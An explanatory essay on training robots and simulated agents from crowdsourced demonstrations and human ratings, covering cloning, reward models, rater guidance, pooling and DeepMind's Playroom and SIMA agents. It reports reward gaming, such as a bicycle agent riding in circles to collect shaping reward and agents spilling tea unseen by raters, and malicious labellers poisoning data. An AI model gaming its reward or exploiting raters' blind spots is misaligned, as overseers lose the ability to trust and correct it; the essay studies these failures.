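# Training embodied agents with crowdsourced human feedback, and the unintended behaviour that training can pass on

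## How people's actions and judgements train an embodied agent

An embodied agent is a robot, or a character in a simulated world, that perceives its surroundings and acts in them through a body. Many such agents learn from people in two ways. Demonstrators carry out tasks while a computer records them, and the agent learns to copy the recordings. Raters judge what the agent does, and the agent learns to act in ways they rate more highly. Paid workers and volunteers now supply both on a large scale. In *LeRobot*, a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) count more than 16,000 openly shared datasets from over 2,200 contributors. An agent can also learn things from these recordings and judgements that nobody meant to teach it.

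Human judgements help train an agent to follow instructions that are hard to capture in code. Without human judges, training an agent to "put the cup near me" requires a programmer to write a reward function, which is code that inspects the room and returns a high number when the agent has done what the speaker asked. A first attempt might return 1 whenever the cup is within half a metre of the speaker. But it would also return 1 for a cup on the floor behind the speaker's chair or on top of their laptop. Half a metre is fine at a desk but too far for someone lying in bed with one arm in plaster. The code also has to recognise other ways of making the request, such as "bring my tea over" or "closer, please".

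*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, uses almost the same example. It points out that a usable reward has to cope with all the ways of wording the request and all the ways of fulfilling it or failing to. The reward also has to ignore irrelevant details, such as the cup's colour, and settle what counts as near. A programmer can fix each flaw, but new ones keep turning up. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, had already ruled out programmed rewards for its Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms full of toys and household objects. Nobody could list the possible interactions in advance, and whether one had gone well was often a matter of opinion.

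Programmed rewards work for narrow tasks with a checkable result, but they extend poorly beyond them. Abramson and colleagues trained one agent on scripted rewards for six simple tasks, and it did well on those tasks but poorly when interacting with people. A person watching can see at once whether a cup is near enough to its target, even if she could not write down the rule she is using.

### Copying and rewarding

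Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. In practice, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. If the agent is holding the cup and can see the speaker, its policy might give 0.8 to walking forward, 0.1 to turning left and the remaining 0.1 to all other actions. An *episode* is one recorded run from start to finish. In the Playhouse, an episode lasts five minutes, and the person giving instructions gets through about four instructions in that time.

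*Behavioural cloning* trains the policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The Interactive Agents Team adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{K} \ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything the demonstrator had observed in recording $n$ up to step $t$, and $a_{n,t}$ is what she did next. $B$ is the number of recordings in a batch, and $K$ is the length of the stretch that the sum covers. If the demonstrator turned left at the table and the policy had given that action a probability of 0.1, the step adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the step adds only 0.22, whether or not turning left was a good idea.

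*Reinforcement learning* does need a measure of good and bad. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after a step, say 1 when the cup comes to rest beside the speaker and 0 otherwise. The agent tries things out, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the agent values later reward. At 0 only the immediate reward counts. At 1 a reward at the end of the episode counts as much as one now. With the 0.96 that Abramson and colleagues chose, a reward ten steps away keeps about two thirds of its face value and one fifty steps away keeps 13%.

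If the agent carries the cup round the left of the sofa on some tries and round the right on others, and the left brings the reward sooner, training makes left more likely, even if no demonstrator ever went left. Reinforcement learning is attractive because the agent can learn behaviour that nobody demonstrated and so outdo the people it started from, but this is also what makes it dangerous. Cadene and colleagues list two advantages of cloning, that it needs no reward design and that it involves less risky exploration.

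### The order of work

Most projects of this kind use both methods, cloning first. Abramson and colleagues worked in this order:

1. People record themselves in pairs. One player, the *setter*, gives an instruction, and the other, the *solver*, carries it out.
2. Engineers train a clone of the solvers.
3. New setters give instructions to the clone. In some episodes a second person watches and, when the agent fails, seizes control of its body, finishes the task and hands control back. This is a *takeover*.
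4. Raters watch the recordings and mark moments at which the agent got closer to what the setter wanted, or further from it.
5. Engineers fit a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict those judgements.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the agent further, with the reward model's output as the reward.
7. People give the new agent live instructions and say whether it succeeded.
8. The new agent goes back to step 3, and its episodes supply fresh material for the raters.

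The clone comes first because an untrained policy moves at random. The Interactive Agents Team judged that people could not score enough random movement, or score it fast enough, to turn it into useful behaviour. The team also expected people to play longer with an agent that showed some basic sense.

The loop back to step 3 matters because a reward model is what Abramson and colleagues call "local". Its scores are meaningful only for behaviour similar to what raters have already judged. As training moves the policy away from that behaviour, people have to judge the new behaviour.

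In step 6, the software rebuilds the room from a recorded episode and replays the setter's part while the agent acts freely. No person is present, so the replayed setter cannot answer a question or object to what the agent is doing.

People who train physical robots combine the same elements differently. Their demonstrators usually operate the robot by remote control. Cadene and colleagues describe a method that supplements recordings of these demonstrations with a learned classifier that recognises success, replacing a hand-written reward, and with people who intervene while the robot trains. They report that it can reach near-perfect success on difficult handling tasks after one to two hours on a real robot.

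### Two meanings of "shaping"

Researchers often call training by human approval "shaping". The older of the word's two meanings comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals. Skinner taught a pigeon to peck a spot by feeding it first for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) applies this meaning to software. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval by pressing a button or saying "yes" or "no". When the trainer can only approve, the method is called clicker training, as it is with dogs. If a trainer wanted a cup near her and her approval was the only signal the agent got, she would approve at first when the agent turned towards the cup, later only when it picked the cup up, and finally only when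 it set the cup down within her reach.

In the narrower technical sense, the task already has a reward $R$, and the programmer adds a second term $F$ to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent trains on $R+F$ while the programmer still evaluates it on $R$ alone. For the cup, $R$ might be 1 on delivery and $F$ might be 0.1 for each step towards the speaker. If there is no penalty for stepping back, the agent can keep collecting $F$ by walking up and backing off until the episode ends. Bahrpeyma describes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward without arriving. A year later, Ng and colleagues proved that one form of $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged.

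The choice of meaning for "shaping" affects what counts as a mistake. If $R$ is written down, anyone can show that the circling bicycle failed. When human approval is the whole reward, there is no $R$ to check the behaviour against, so someone has to go back and ask people whether it was a mistake. The reward models of step 5 belong with the second case because they replace $R$ instead of adding to it, so they are not shaping by Bahrpeyma's definition.

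### Three routes for unintended behaviour

*Unintended behaviour* is behaviour that training produced and that the people who set the task did not want or did not foresee. An agent can acquire it in three ways.

An agent trained by cloning may copy its demonstrators' bad habits. If the people in the recordings carried cups with a thumb hooked over the rim, because the controls made that the quickest grip, the clone would do the same and could put its thumb in the drink. Cloning scores the agent on how well it matches the demonstrators, so copying a bad habit counts as much as copying a good one. The Interactive Agents Team warned that undesirable biases might pervade recordings that nobody checked. Idling is a clear candidate for a copied habit in the team's own dataset, where the average "idling proportion" is 0.69, which suggests that the players spent much of their time doing nothing.

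Raters may reward an agent for behaviour that causes harm they can't see. Suppose an agent spills tea on the carpet while delivering a cup, and the recording doesn't show the spill. Raters see the cup arrive and mark the moment as good, and they like quick deliveries best, so training favours speed and the agent spills more. Even careful raters can train unintended behaviour. Abramson and colleagues suspect that people find it easiest to judge short stretches of behaviour. An agent that learns from such judgements may avoid a step that usually looks like a setback, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

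Unintended behaviour can also arise in a situation that neither the recordings nor the marks covered. Suppose every demonstrator set the cup on a table beside a seated person. If the person is now lying on a rug with no table in reach, the agent might let go of the cup at table height. The Interactive Agents Team explains that embodied agents get into such situations easily because what they observe next depends on what they have just done, so a small departure from the recordings leads to states that no recording contains. The reward model has no marks from those states either, so its score is a guess. A milder form of this problem occurs in ordinary robot work. Cadene and colleagues note that ACT, a popular type of policy in their library, can learn one task from as few as 50 demonstrations but needs retraining whenever the experimental conditions change.

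The right repair for a fault depends on where it came from. Someone who finds the agent's thumb in the tea can check the recordings to see whether the demonstrators did the same. If they did, better recordings should help. If they didn't, she can check whether the raters' marks favoured it. If they didn't either, the agent probably needs examples of the new situation. Real cases may be less clear. Abramson and colleagues start their agent from a clone and then train it on copying and reward at the same time, so a single habit can have two sources.

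### Controlling a body in a room

*Controllability* is the degree to which people can predict, direct, correct and stop such an agent. They can predict it if, after watching it carry twenty empty cups, they have a fair idea of what it will do with a full one. They can direct it if saying "the other side, please" changes where it puts the cup. They can correct it if further training stops it from putting its thumb in the tea without introducing a new fault. They can stop it if they can make it halt halfway across the room with the cup in its hand.

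An agent that is easy to direct may not be easy to predict or stop. It may follow instructions well and still surprise people when it handles a full cup. The usual headline figure, the success rate on instructions, mainly measures how well people can direct the agent. In the Playhouse, stopping the agent depends least on what it has learned, because during a takeover the software suppresses the agent's own movements and speech and the person's controls drive the body. The weak point is the person, who has to notice that something is wrong. The person watches from the agent's viewpoint and is told to step in at a prominent failure, so a slow drip from a tilted cup may not prompt a takeover.

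Mistakes also do more harm when an agent has a body, because they can cause immediate and permanent damage, such as a broken cup. A bad paragraph does no harm until someone acts on it, although a program that deletes files has the same problem as a robot. Knox and Stone give the extreme case of a self-driving car, which should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. This is one reason to start in simulation, where a restart undoes the damage. *A roadmap for AI in robotics (2025)* adds that simulation provides enough rounds of practice and that feedback from real robots may be incomplete or late.

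Irreversibility also makes judging harder. A rater can compare two answers from a language model to the same prompt side by side. To compare two attempts by a robot fairly, someone must first return the room to its original state between attempts, which Abramson and colleagues observe may be difficult or tedious.

A rater can read all of a short text, but a rater judging an embodied agent sees only what a recording shows. In the Playhouse, the recording shows the solver's own view. Abramson and colleagues told their raters to give a negative mark if the solver knocked over other objects, but raters can't see a vase that falls over behind the solver, so they don't mark it. When two moments have no marks between them, the training procedure pulls the reward model's scores for them closer together. The model is therefore trained to score the scene as no worse after the vase falls than before.

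## Setting tasks for a crowd and checking its work

Thousands of people now film themselves doing housework so that companies can train robots on the footage. Yang reports in CNN's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, California, has about 4,000 such contractors in 71 countries, who together send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Each contractor gets a head strap for a camera, filming instructions and a list of chores such as cooking, gardening and pet care, and must submit at least ten hours of video a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* reports that Micro1 has only 1,000 people in 60 countries, so either the company grew fast or the two outlets counted different things.

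Micro1 has many competitors. The Los Angeles Times reports that Scale AI has gathered 100,000 hours of footage for robotics and that Sunain, a start-up, has 25,000 contributors in 30 countries, though some supply voice or text. In October, *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) described the same work across India. In November, *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reported that another start-up, Memories.ai, had opened a platform for gig workers' videos and claimed to have three frontier AI labs as customers.

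China has also invested in remote operation. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 40 state-owned centres where people in virtual-reality headsets operate robots, and Yang reports plans for at least 60. Zhou (2026) writes in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* that the Chinese industry is mobilising large populations to collect data.

Filming usually pays between $5 and $20 an hour, depending on the region, but Instawork, a staffing firm, pays $80 for two hours of footage in Los Angeles. A medical student in Nigeria earns $15 an hour, according to The Insider's *Работники из Нигерии и Индии снимают себя за домашними делами*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

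The founder of Objectways, which collects and labels such videos, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. If a company pays $10 for every hour submitted, each usable hour costs it about $20. If it pays only for footage it accepts, a contributor has to film for about two hours to earn $10.

Rejections can change what contributors film. The Los Angeles Times describes a couple in Pasadena who filmed themselves cooking but weren't paid because reviewers said steam had blocked the picture. They have avoided steamy dishes ever since. If other contributors do the same, a robot trained on their videos will rarely see a boiling pan, even though nobody chose to exclude them.

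The task text has a similar effect. Instawork asks for scripted chores of two to fifteen minutes and has people narrate as they go. Sunain encourages contributors to behave naturally and jump between tasks. Someone who hears a tap running while she cooks will turn it off, then come back to the stove. That interruption would spoil a clip called "cooking", but a household robot needs to learn it. Even people who choose their own tasks can only film what they have at home. The Insider mentions workers in small flats who struggle to come up with enough scenarios.

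### What each kind of recording leaves out

Companies record behaviour in three main ways.

| Method | Main cost | How the actions get into the data | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control of a robot | The robot and its controls | The computer records the robot's commands | Variety of homes, since the robot usually stays in one place |
| Play in a simulator | Building the simulator, then players' time | The computer records every action | Realistic contact, such as the grip needed to lift a glass |
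| Head-camera video | A phone or camera, plus wages | People or software infer them from the picture | Force, touch and anything outside the frame |

The third column matters because behavioural cloning requires a record of what the demonstrator did at each step. A head-camera video shows a hand closing on a jar but contains no robot command. Someone has to estimate the hand's movement from the video and then translate it for a gripper that may have two fingers. If the estimate is wrong, cloning trains the robot to copy the wrong movement. Sunain gives some contributors wrist cameras to capture hand movements that a head camera misses, but they don't measure how hard the hand is squeezing.

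Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) say in *RoboCrowd* that methods based on human video often struggle with anything beyond picking things up and putting them down unless they also have a lot of real robot data. Yang cites newer evidence in favour of video, a February report in which the chip designer Nvidia said that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video had improved success on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and unscrewing bottle caps by more than 50%. Nvidia was reporting on its own work. The two claims are compatible because Nvidia used the video in addition to robot training.

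Crowdsourced remote control predates the filming boom. RoboTurk, which appeared in 2018, let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace give robot demonstrations through a smartphone. A 2019 follow-up had "hundreds of hours" in its title. Mirchandani and colleagues credit RoboTurk with showing that crowd recordings could help train a policy, but they point out that remote workers have trouble with precise tasks. Workers can't judge depth well on a small screen, and the robot's arm may hide the object. When something goes wrong in a real room, recovering remotely is also hard. The interface therefore limits what even willing workers can demonstrate.

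### A robot beside a café

Mirchandani and colleagues set up a two-armed robot called ALOHA near a university café for two weeks. Users moved one pair of arms by hand, and a second pair behind plexiglass copied the movement. They signed in with a university card, so participation was limited to cardholders who happened to pass by, most often at lunchtime. After a tutorial that took less than a minute, they could start recording. The 231 volunteers recorded 817 episodes. They spent 54.2% of the time on the set tasks, 9.6% on the tutorial and 36.1% playing around, for example trying to unwrap a sweet with the grippers.

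The researchers describe the arrangement with two utility functions, $J_I$ for what the user gets out of a session and $J_P$ for how useful her recording is to them. An incentive is *aligned* if it changes her behaviour in a way that raises both. A user who wants a sweet and steers the robot to fetch one raises both, because she gets the sweet and the researchers get a useful recording. A user who tries to unwrap the sweet with the robot has more fun but adds little to a dataset about fetching sweets, although the researchers suggest that free play may help train more general policies.

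The first of the three incentives tested was the sweets themselves. On the first day, users could pick up either a Hi-Chew or a Tootsie Roll, and the two tasks were about equally hard. In a separate survey of 16 people, 81% preferred the Hi-Chew. Users at the café spent twice as much time on the Hi-Chew task as on the Tootsie Roll task.

The second incentive was an interesting challenge. Users could take a Hi-Chew from an open bin, or open a zip bag, take one out and close the bag again. They spent 4.18 times as long on the bag as on the bin. In another pairing, they spent 1.5 times as long getting jelly beans from a dispenser as picking up a Hershey's Kiss, although 62% of those surveyed preferred the Kiss. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that people like hard tasks. They may be right, but they measured time, and one attempt at the bag should take longer than one at the bin. The hard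 tasks also earned 20 points on a leaderboard, compared with 10 for the easy ones.

The leaderboard was the third incentive. Users who looked at it gave more demonstrations, and better ones on average. This is only a correlation, since keen users are probably more likely to look. The points also depended on users reporting their own success, so anyone could raise their rank by reporting a failure as a success.

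The researchers scored the quality of every step of every recording by hand. Free play got 0. Work on a set task got 3 if it was smooth and needed no more than two retries, 2 if it needed up to four retries or had a slight fault such as grabbing two sweets, and 1 if it was worse. It also got 1 if the user did the task very differently from the experts, for example with the other arm. If the experts used the right arm, a user who fetched the sweet perfectly with the left would get the same score as someone who fumbled it five times, and a project that discarded everything below 2 would lose both attempts.

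Retries may not deserve a low score either. When Mirchandani and colleagues trained policies on the crowd's data and expert demonstrations, some policies learned to grasp again after a miss, a helpful behaviour that the expert demonstrations didn't show. Other policies picked up several sweets at once. For the Hershey's Kiss, adding the crowd's data and then fine-tuning on expert data raised success from 20% to 35%. For the jelly beans, the same procedure lowered the score from 48.9 to 19.7 out of 100, perhaps because people had done that task in so many different ways.

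The researchers also looked for easier ways to judge quality. Users who completed the tutorial smoothly tended to give better demonstrations later, though the correlation was weak. Users' ratings of their own sessions were less useful. Those who gave low ratings produced worse recordings on average, but the recordings of those who gave high ratings ranged from poor to excellent.

### Rating instructions as a reward

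Raters also work from a task text, and it has even more influence, because it defines what counts as good. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes the guidance that DeepMind gave its raters. They were to make a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or did something that brought it closer, and a negative mark when the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. DeepMind illustrated this with the instruction to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom:

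| Positive events | Negative events |
|---|---|
| The solver picks up the orange duck | The solver picks up something else |
| The solver moves into the bedroom | The solver wanders into another room |
| The solver puts the duck on the shelf | The solver puts the duck somewhere else |
| | The solver says something random |
| | The solver knocks over other objects |

Raters also judged each thing the solver said. They gave positive marks to correct, relevant answers and to relevant questions, such as which of two balls the setter meant. Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode, and DeepMind fitted its reward model to these marks. The reward was therefore unlikely to reflect anything the guidance led raters to overlook.

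If the duck is in the kitchen, a rater who follows the guidance to the letter will mark the solver down for going to fetch it, because the list of negative events includes entering a room that isn't the bedroom. A sensible rater would ignore the list here, but another might not. The guidance also doesn't cover how the solver does things, so setting the duck gently on the shelf and flinging it there count the same. If the solver stands still for a minute, the rater may leave the whole minute unmarked, because the solver has made no clear mistake and done nothing irrelevant. All negative marks also count equally, so knocking over a single toy block counts as much as knocking over a tower that the setter has just finished building.

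DeepMind also gave the setters written prompts, 15 for instructions and 10 for questions, and combined them with 10 *modifiers*, which constrain the wording. If the prompt was to have something put on top of something else and the modifier was to use negation words, a setter might say "put a block that isn't red on the bed". Another modifier banned the words "bed", "door" and "window". The 250 possible combinations discourage setters from repeating the same few requests.

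None of the prompts has the setter interrupt the solver, change her mind or tell it to stop. One involves two instructions in a row, but the setter is supposed to wait until the solver has finished the first. Setters could still say "stop", and one prompt lets them choose any activity. But a dataset collected this way will probably contain few examples of an agent stopping on request, a behaviour people will later want to rely on.

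Raters can also compare two recordings instead of marking moments in one. For *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting human feedback, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of short videos and had them choose the better one or call it a tie. In one task the videos show a simulated two-legged robot that is supposed to move as far right as possible while using little energy. If one robot walks normally and the other hops on one leg or is about to fall, the normal walker wins even if it covers less ground. If both walk normally, the one that gets further wins. A reward that measured only distance would favour the hopper whenever it got further.

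The stated goal includes energy use, but none of the rules for choosing mention it, and a rater can hardly see it in a video. If two robots walk equally far and one wastes twice as much energy, the rater will probably call it a tie. The resulting reward may therefore barely measure energy use. Yuan and colleagues' platform also lets raters compare walkers' speed, stride, torso height and other attributes separately. These comparisons give more information than a single choice, but only about the listed attributes.

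### Checking raters against experts

Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 paid annotators aged 18 to 45, from many professions and with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They gave the annotators written instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in a small number of items that experts had labelled, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked labels during the work and rewrote the task description when they found a common misunderstanding.

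To test these measures, the researchers had experts label 300 clips of a simulated car turning left at a crossing. They then collected crowd labels with the task description alone, with the examples added, and with both the examples and the filter. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a single driving task. The filter also produces some of the agreement by removing labels from people who disagree with the experts, who were the researchers themselves. The check would reject both careless annotators and those with a different but defensible idea of safe driving. The result shows that a crowd can learn to apply someone else's standard, which is useful if the standard is good.

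The labels were good enough to train on. Yuan and colleagues compared them with a hand-designed reward and with labels from a *scripted teacher*, a program that picks whichever clip scores higher on that reward. Across three driving tasks, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, against 63% with scripted labels and 70% with the hand-designed reward, which combined eight factors. In the video game Breakout, crowd labels gave an average score of 33.5, far above the 3.0 from scripted labels but well below the 79.9 from the hand-designed reward. Each figure averages only three training runs.

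### Pooling several raters

If one rater is unreliable, it helps to ask several and take the majority. Suppose three raters judge whether a robot delivered a cup safely, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

So the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five raters it would be right 94.2% of the time.

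The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the second and third raters add nothing. Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose the robot spills tea out of view in 10% of the recordings, so every rater gets those wrong, and each rater is right about 89% of the time on the rest. Each rater is then right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of three is right only 87% of the time. Hiring more raters can never raise that above 90%, because nobody can see the spills, so adding a second camera that shows them would help more than adding a hundred raters.

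Pooling also costs money, and large projects often do without it. DeepMind averaged 1.2 raters per episode, so most episodes had no second rating to compare.

A simple majority gives a careful rater and a careless one the same vote. Statisticians have worked on this since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the true answers and each person's error rate together. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to agents that learn from several trainers. They start from an earlier method, Advise, in which a single trainer calls actions right or wrong. The agent combines this feedback with the policy $\pi_R$ that it has learned from ordinary rewards:

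$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_R(a \mid s)\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, and $C$ is the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct. $\Delta(s,a)$ is the number of times she has called the action right minus the number of times she has called it wrong. One approval from a trainer who is right 90% of the time multiplies the action's weight by 9. If she is right 60% of the time, it multiplies the weight by 1.5, and if she answers at random, it leaves the weight unchanged. If she is right only 30% of the time, her approval multiplies the weight by 0.43, so it counts against the action.

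With several trainers of known reliability, the factors multiply. If a trainer who is right 90% of the time approves of an action and two who are right 60% of the time disapprove, the action's weight is multiplied by $9 / 1.5^2 = 4$, and the agent becomes more likely to take the action even though most of the trainers disapproved.

In practice nobody knows in advance how reliable each trainer is. Erskine and colleagues' method starts with an estimate of which actions are best, checks how often each trainer agrees with it, gives more weight to those who agree more often, and then revises the estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate and the weights stabilise. The estimate is based partly on what the agent has learned from its ordinary reward. Where human approval is the only reward, the method lacks this independent evidence, so trainers who share a mistake may look reliable because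 they agree with each other, while the one trainer who noticed the spilled tea looks unreliable.

The method also saves effort by sending the trainers the most uncertain cases. After an episode, it calculates the probability that each action the agent took was the best one available. With four possible actions, uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 0.25, which gives no basis for preferring that action to the others.

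All the feedback in these experiments was simulated. Erskine and colleagues trained a program to act as the expert and created four artificial trainers from it that were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agents learned small grid games and a simulated task of controlling blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. For the virtual adult, glucose stayed in the healthy range for 60.6% of training time without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on random actions and 88.6% with feedback on uncertain ones. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing which actions received feedback made almost no difference.

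These results suggest that the method works well when trainers make random errors at a steady rate. Human raters also get tired, misread instructions and overlook the same things as each other. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which scripted labels often disagreed with human ones, so success with artificial trainers is weak evidence about real crowds. Erskine and colleagues say they still need to collect human data and test the method against hostile trainers.

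### Careless and malicious contributors

Careless contributors are the easier problem. Someone who labels videos without watching them makes mistakes throughout, so a few items with known answers will usually identify her, and other raters can outvote her in the meantime. Bad pay rules can make careful people careless too. If a company pays per label and never checks the work, people who watch each video to the end earn less per hour than those who don't.

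A malicious contributor can label most items honestly, build up a good record, and give false labels only in the cases she cares about. A reliability score averaged over all her work will hardly change. Several people who agree to give the same false answer can also defeat a majority vote, as can several people who honestly make the same mistake. Companies can make sabotage harder by keeping the check items secret, limiting how much any one person contributes, and having trusted staff review labels for situations where an error could hurt someone.

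It also helps to know who supplied each recording. At the café, Mirchandani and colleagues' card reader linked each episode to a user, so they could have removed one person's recordings and kept the rest. Removing the recordings' influence after training is harder, because deleting the files doesn't change a policy that has already been trained on them.

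## Copying demonstrations, and the errors and habits copied with them

Behavioural cloning treats every recording that survives a project's checks as an example to follow. The loss that adds up $-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ over the recorded steps has a second form that makes this plain. Apart from a constant that training can't change, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi^*}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi^*(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]\right]$$

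Here $s$ is a situation and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrators' way of acting. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrators', and it is zero only when the two agree exactly. The formula does not depend on whether the task succeeded.

Suppose that 70% of demonstrators set a cup down on the table and 30% drop it at the same point. If the policy gives setting the cup down a probability of $q$, the average loss at that step is

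$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A policy that sets the cup down 99% of the time would be far more useful, but its loss is 1.39, so cloning would train it to drop more cups.

### DeepMind's Playroom study

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind tested how much agents could learn by copying people in the Playroom, a simulated space of toys and furniture that preceded the Playhouse. The rooms were L-shaped, so players couldn't see everything from one spot. As in the later Playhouse work, a setter turned a written prompt, here one of 24, into their own instruction or question. The solver had to respond before a two-minute limit ran out. DeepMind called these exchanges language games and collected 610,608 of them, about two years of play.

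The agent saw a small image, 96 by 72 pixels, along with the text of the conversation. It chose actions 15 times a second. DeepMind first trained it by cloning alone and then made three additions:

- Two *auxiliary losses* trained the network to connect words with what it saw. For one, it had to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. For the other, it had to tell which coloured objects were in view, using labels taken from the simulator.
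- In *interactive training*, the agent practised in the Playroom while a copy of itself acted as setter. A second network, the *discriminator*, learned to tell people's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earned more reward the more human its behaviour looked.
- With *setter replay*, half of the practice episodes used the room and the setter's behaviour from a human recording, because the agent's own early instructions were often impossible to carry out.

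Raters then watched recordings of each agent as solver and judged whether it had done what the setter asked.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning without vision | 2.3% |
| Cloning alone | 20.1% |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37.3% |
| The same, with interactive training | 46.8% |
| The same, with setter replay | 57.0% |
| People in the same role | Above 90% |

The best agent succeeded 59.0% of the time when people gave it live instructions, and its failures often came close to what they wanted.

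All three additions made the agent match people better, but none gave it information about whether those people had done well. In interactive training, the reward at each step was $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour came from a person. The reward was 0.69 when $D$ was 0.5 and 2.30 when $D$ was 0.9. A typical human fumble could therefore receive as much reward as a clean grip. The discriminator did take some account of the task, since it gave little reward when the researchers changed the instruction to ask for a robot of a colour that wasn't in the room.

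The researchers admitted that imitation "does not distinguish between human skill and human error". Their recordings contained misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention, and they expected to need human evaluation to remove these flaws. Raters judged that the human players had followed instructions successfully in 93% of episodes.

Some of those failures may have been disagreements about the task. Individual raters agreed with the majority verdict on human solvers only 88% of the time. One setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", probably meaning a red toy aeroplane, and the solver picked up a blue keyboard that was also next to the table. DeepMind counted this as a success, and cloning would train an agent to make the same choice as the solver.

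Each time the researchers doubled the dataset, scores on a set of scripted tests rose by about the same amount. But more recordings of the same people can only bring a clone closer to how those people behave, including their mistakes.

### Where agents trained on human play stand now

The team's next agent was simpler. It was trained with only cloning and one auxiliary loss for matching images to language, without a discriminator or labels from the simulator. DeepMind trained it on nearly three years of play in the Playhouse. According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, it succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, 75% of the rate people achieved in the same role, though the abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself. The people testing it behaved as they had during data collection and didn't look for its weaknesses. In 2022 DeepMind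 improved agents of this kind with a reward learned from raters.

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, has since moved from toy rooms to commercial video games. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) started from a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing. The agent sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. The team then trained it further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check.

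SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completes 65% of test tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71% for people. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, SIMA 1's score is low partly because the tests are now much harder. Time limits, as short as three seconds on some tasks, also lowered the human score.

The 65% reflects reinforcement learning as well as copying. Still, the agent clearly learned to act from this training and not from Gemini's general knowledge. Without the training, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the program-checked tasks and a larger one completed 7.0%.

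*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) says SIMA 2 achieves "human-like play", which is the company's own description of its product. The success rates support this description to some extent, but the SIMA Team warned against reading too much into the comparison with people. People mostly failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they searched badly. SIMA 2 also has a short memory and struggles with long tasks and precise movements. Moufarek and Bolton say the next stage of research will begin in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game whose thousands of players share one world.

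SIMA 2 can also learn without new demonstrations. In a Viking survival game that it hadn't trained on, it practised a fixed set of tasks while a Gemini model scored its attempts. Its average score eventually passed that of experienced human players, although the model that scored this comparison had also supplied the reward. In a separate run, another Gemini model chose the tasks as well, and the resulting agent got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2. Practice like this could gradually remove habits copied from people or leave them unchanged, depending on whether they affect the score.

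### Slips and pauses

A cloned agent can only copy mistakes that its controls let it make. The Playroom agent chose from the roughly 550 most common words in the players' messages, and a single placeholder replaced every other word. This removed rare misspellings before training began, but common ones could remain. Movements were not filtered in this way, so if a player turned the view past a toy and then back, the recording included both movements, and the loss rewarded the agent for predicting both.

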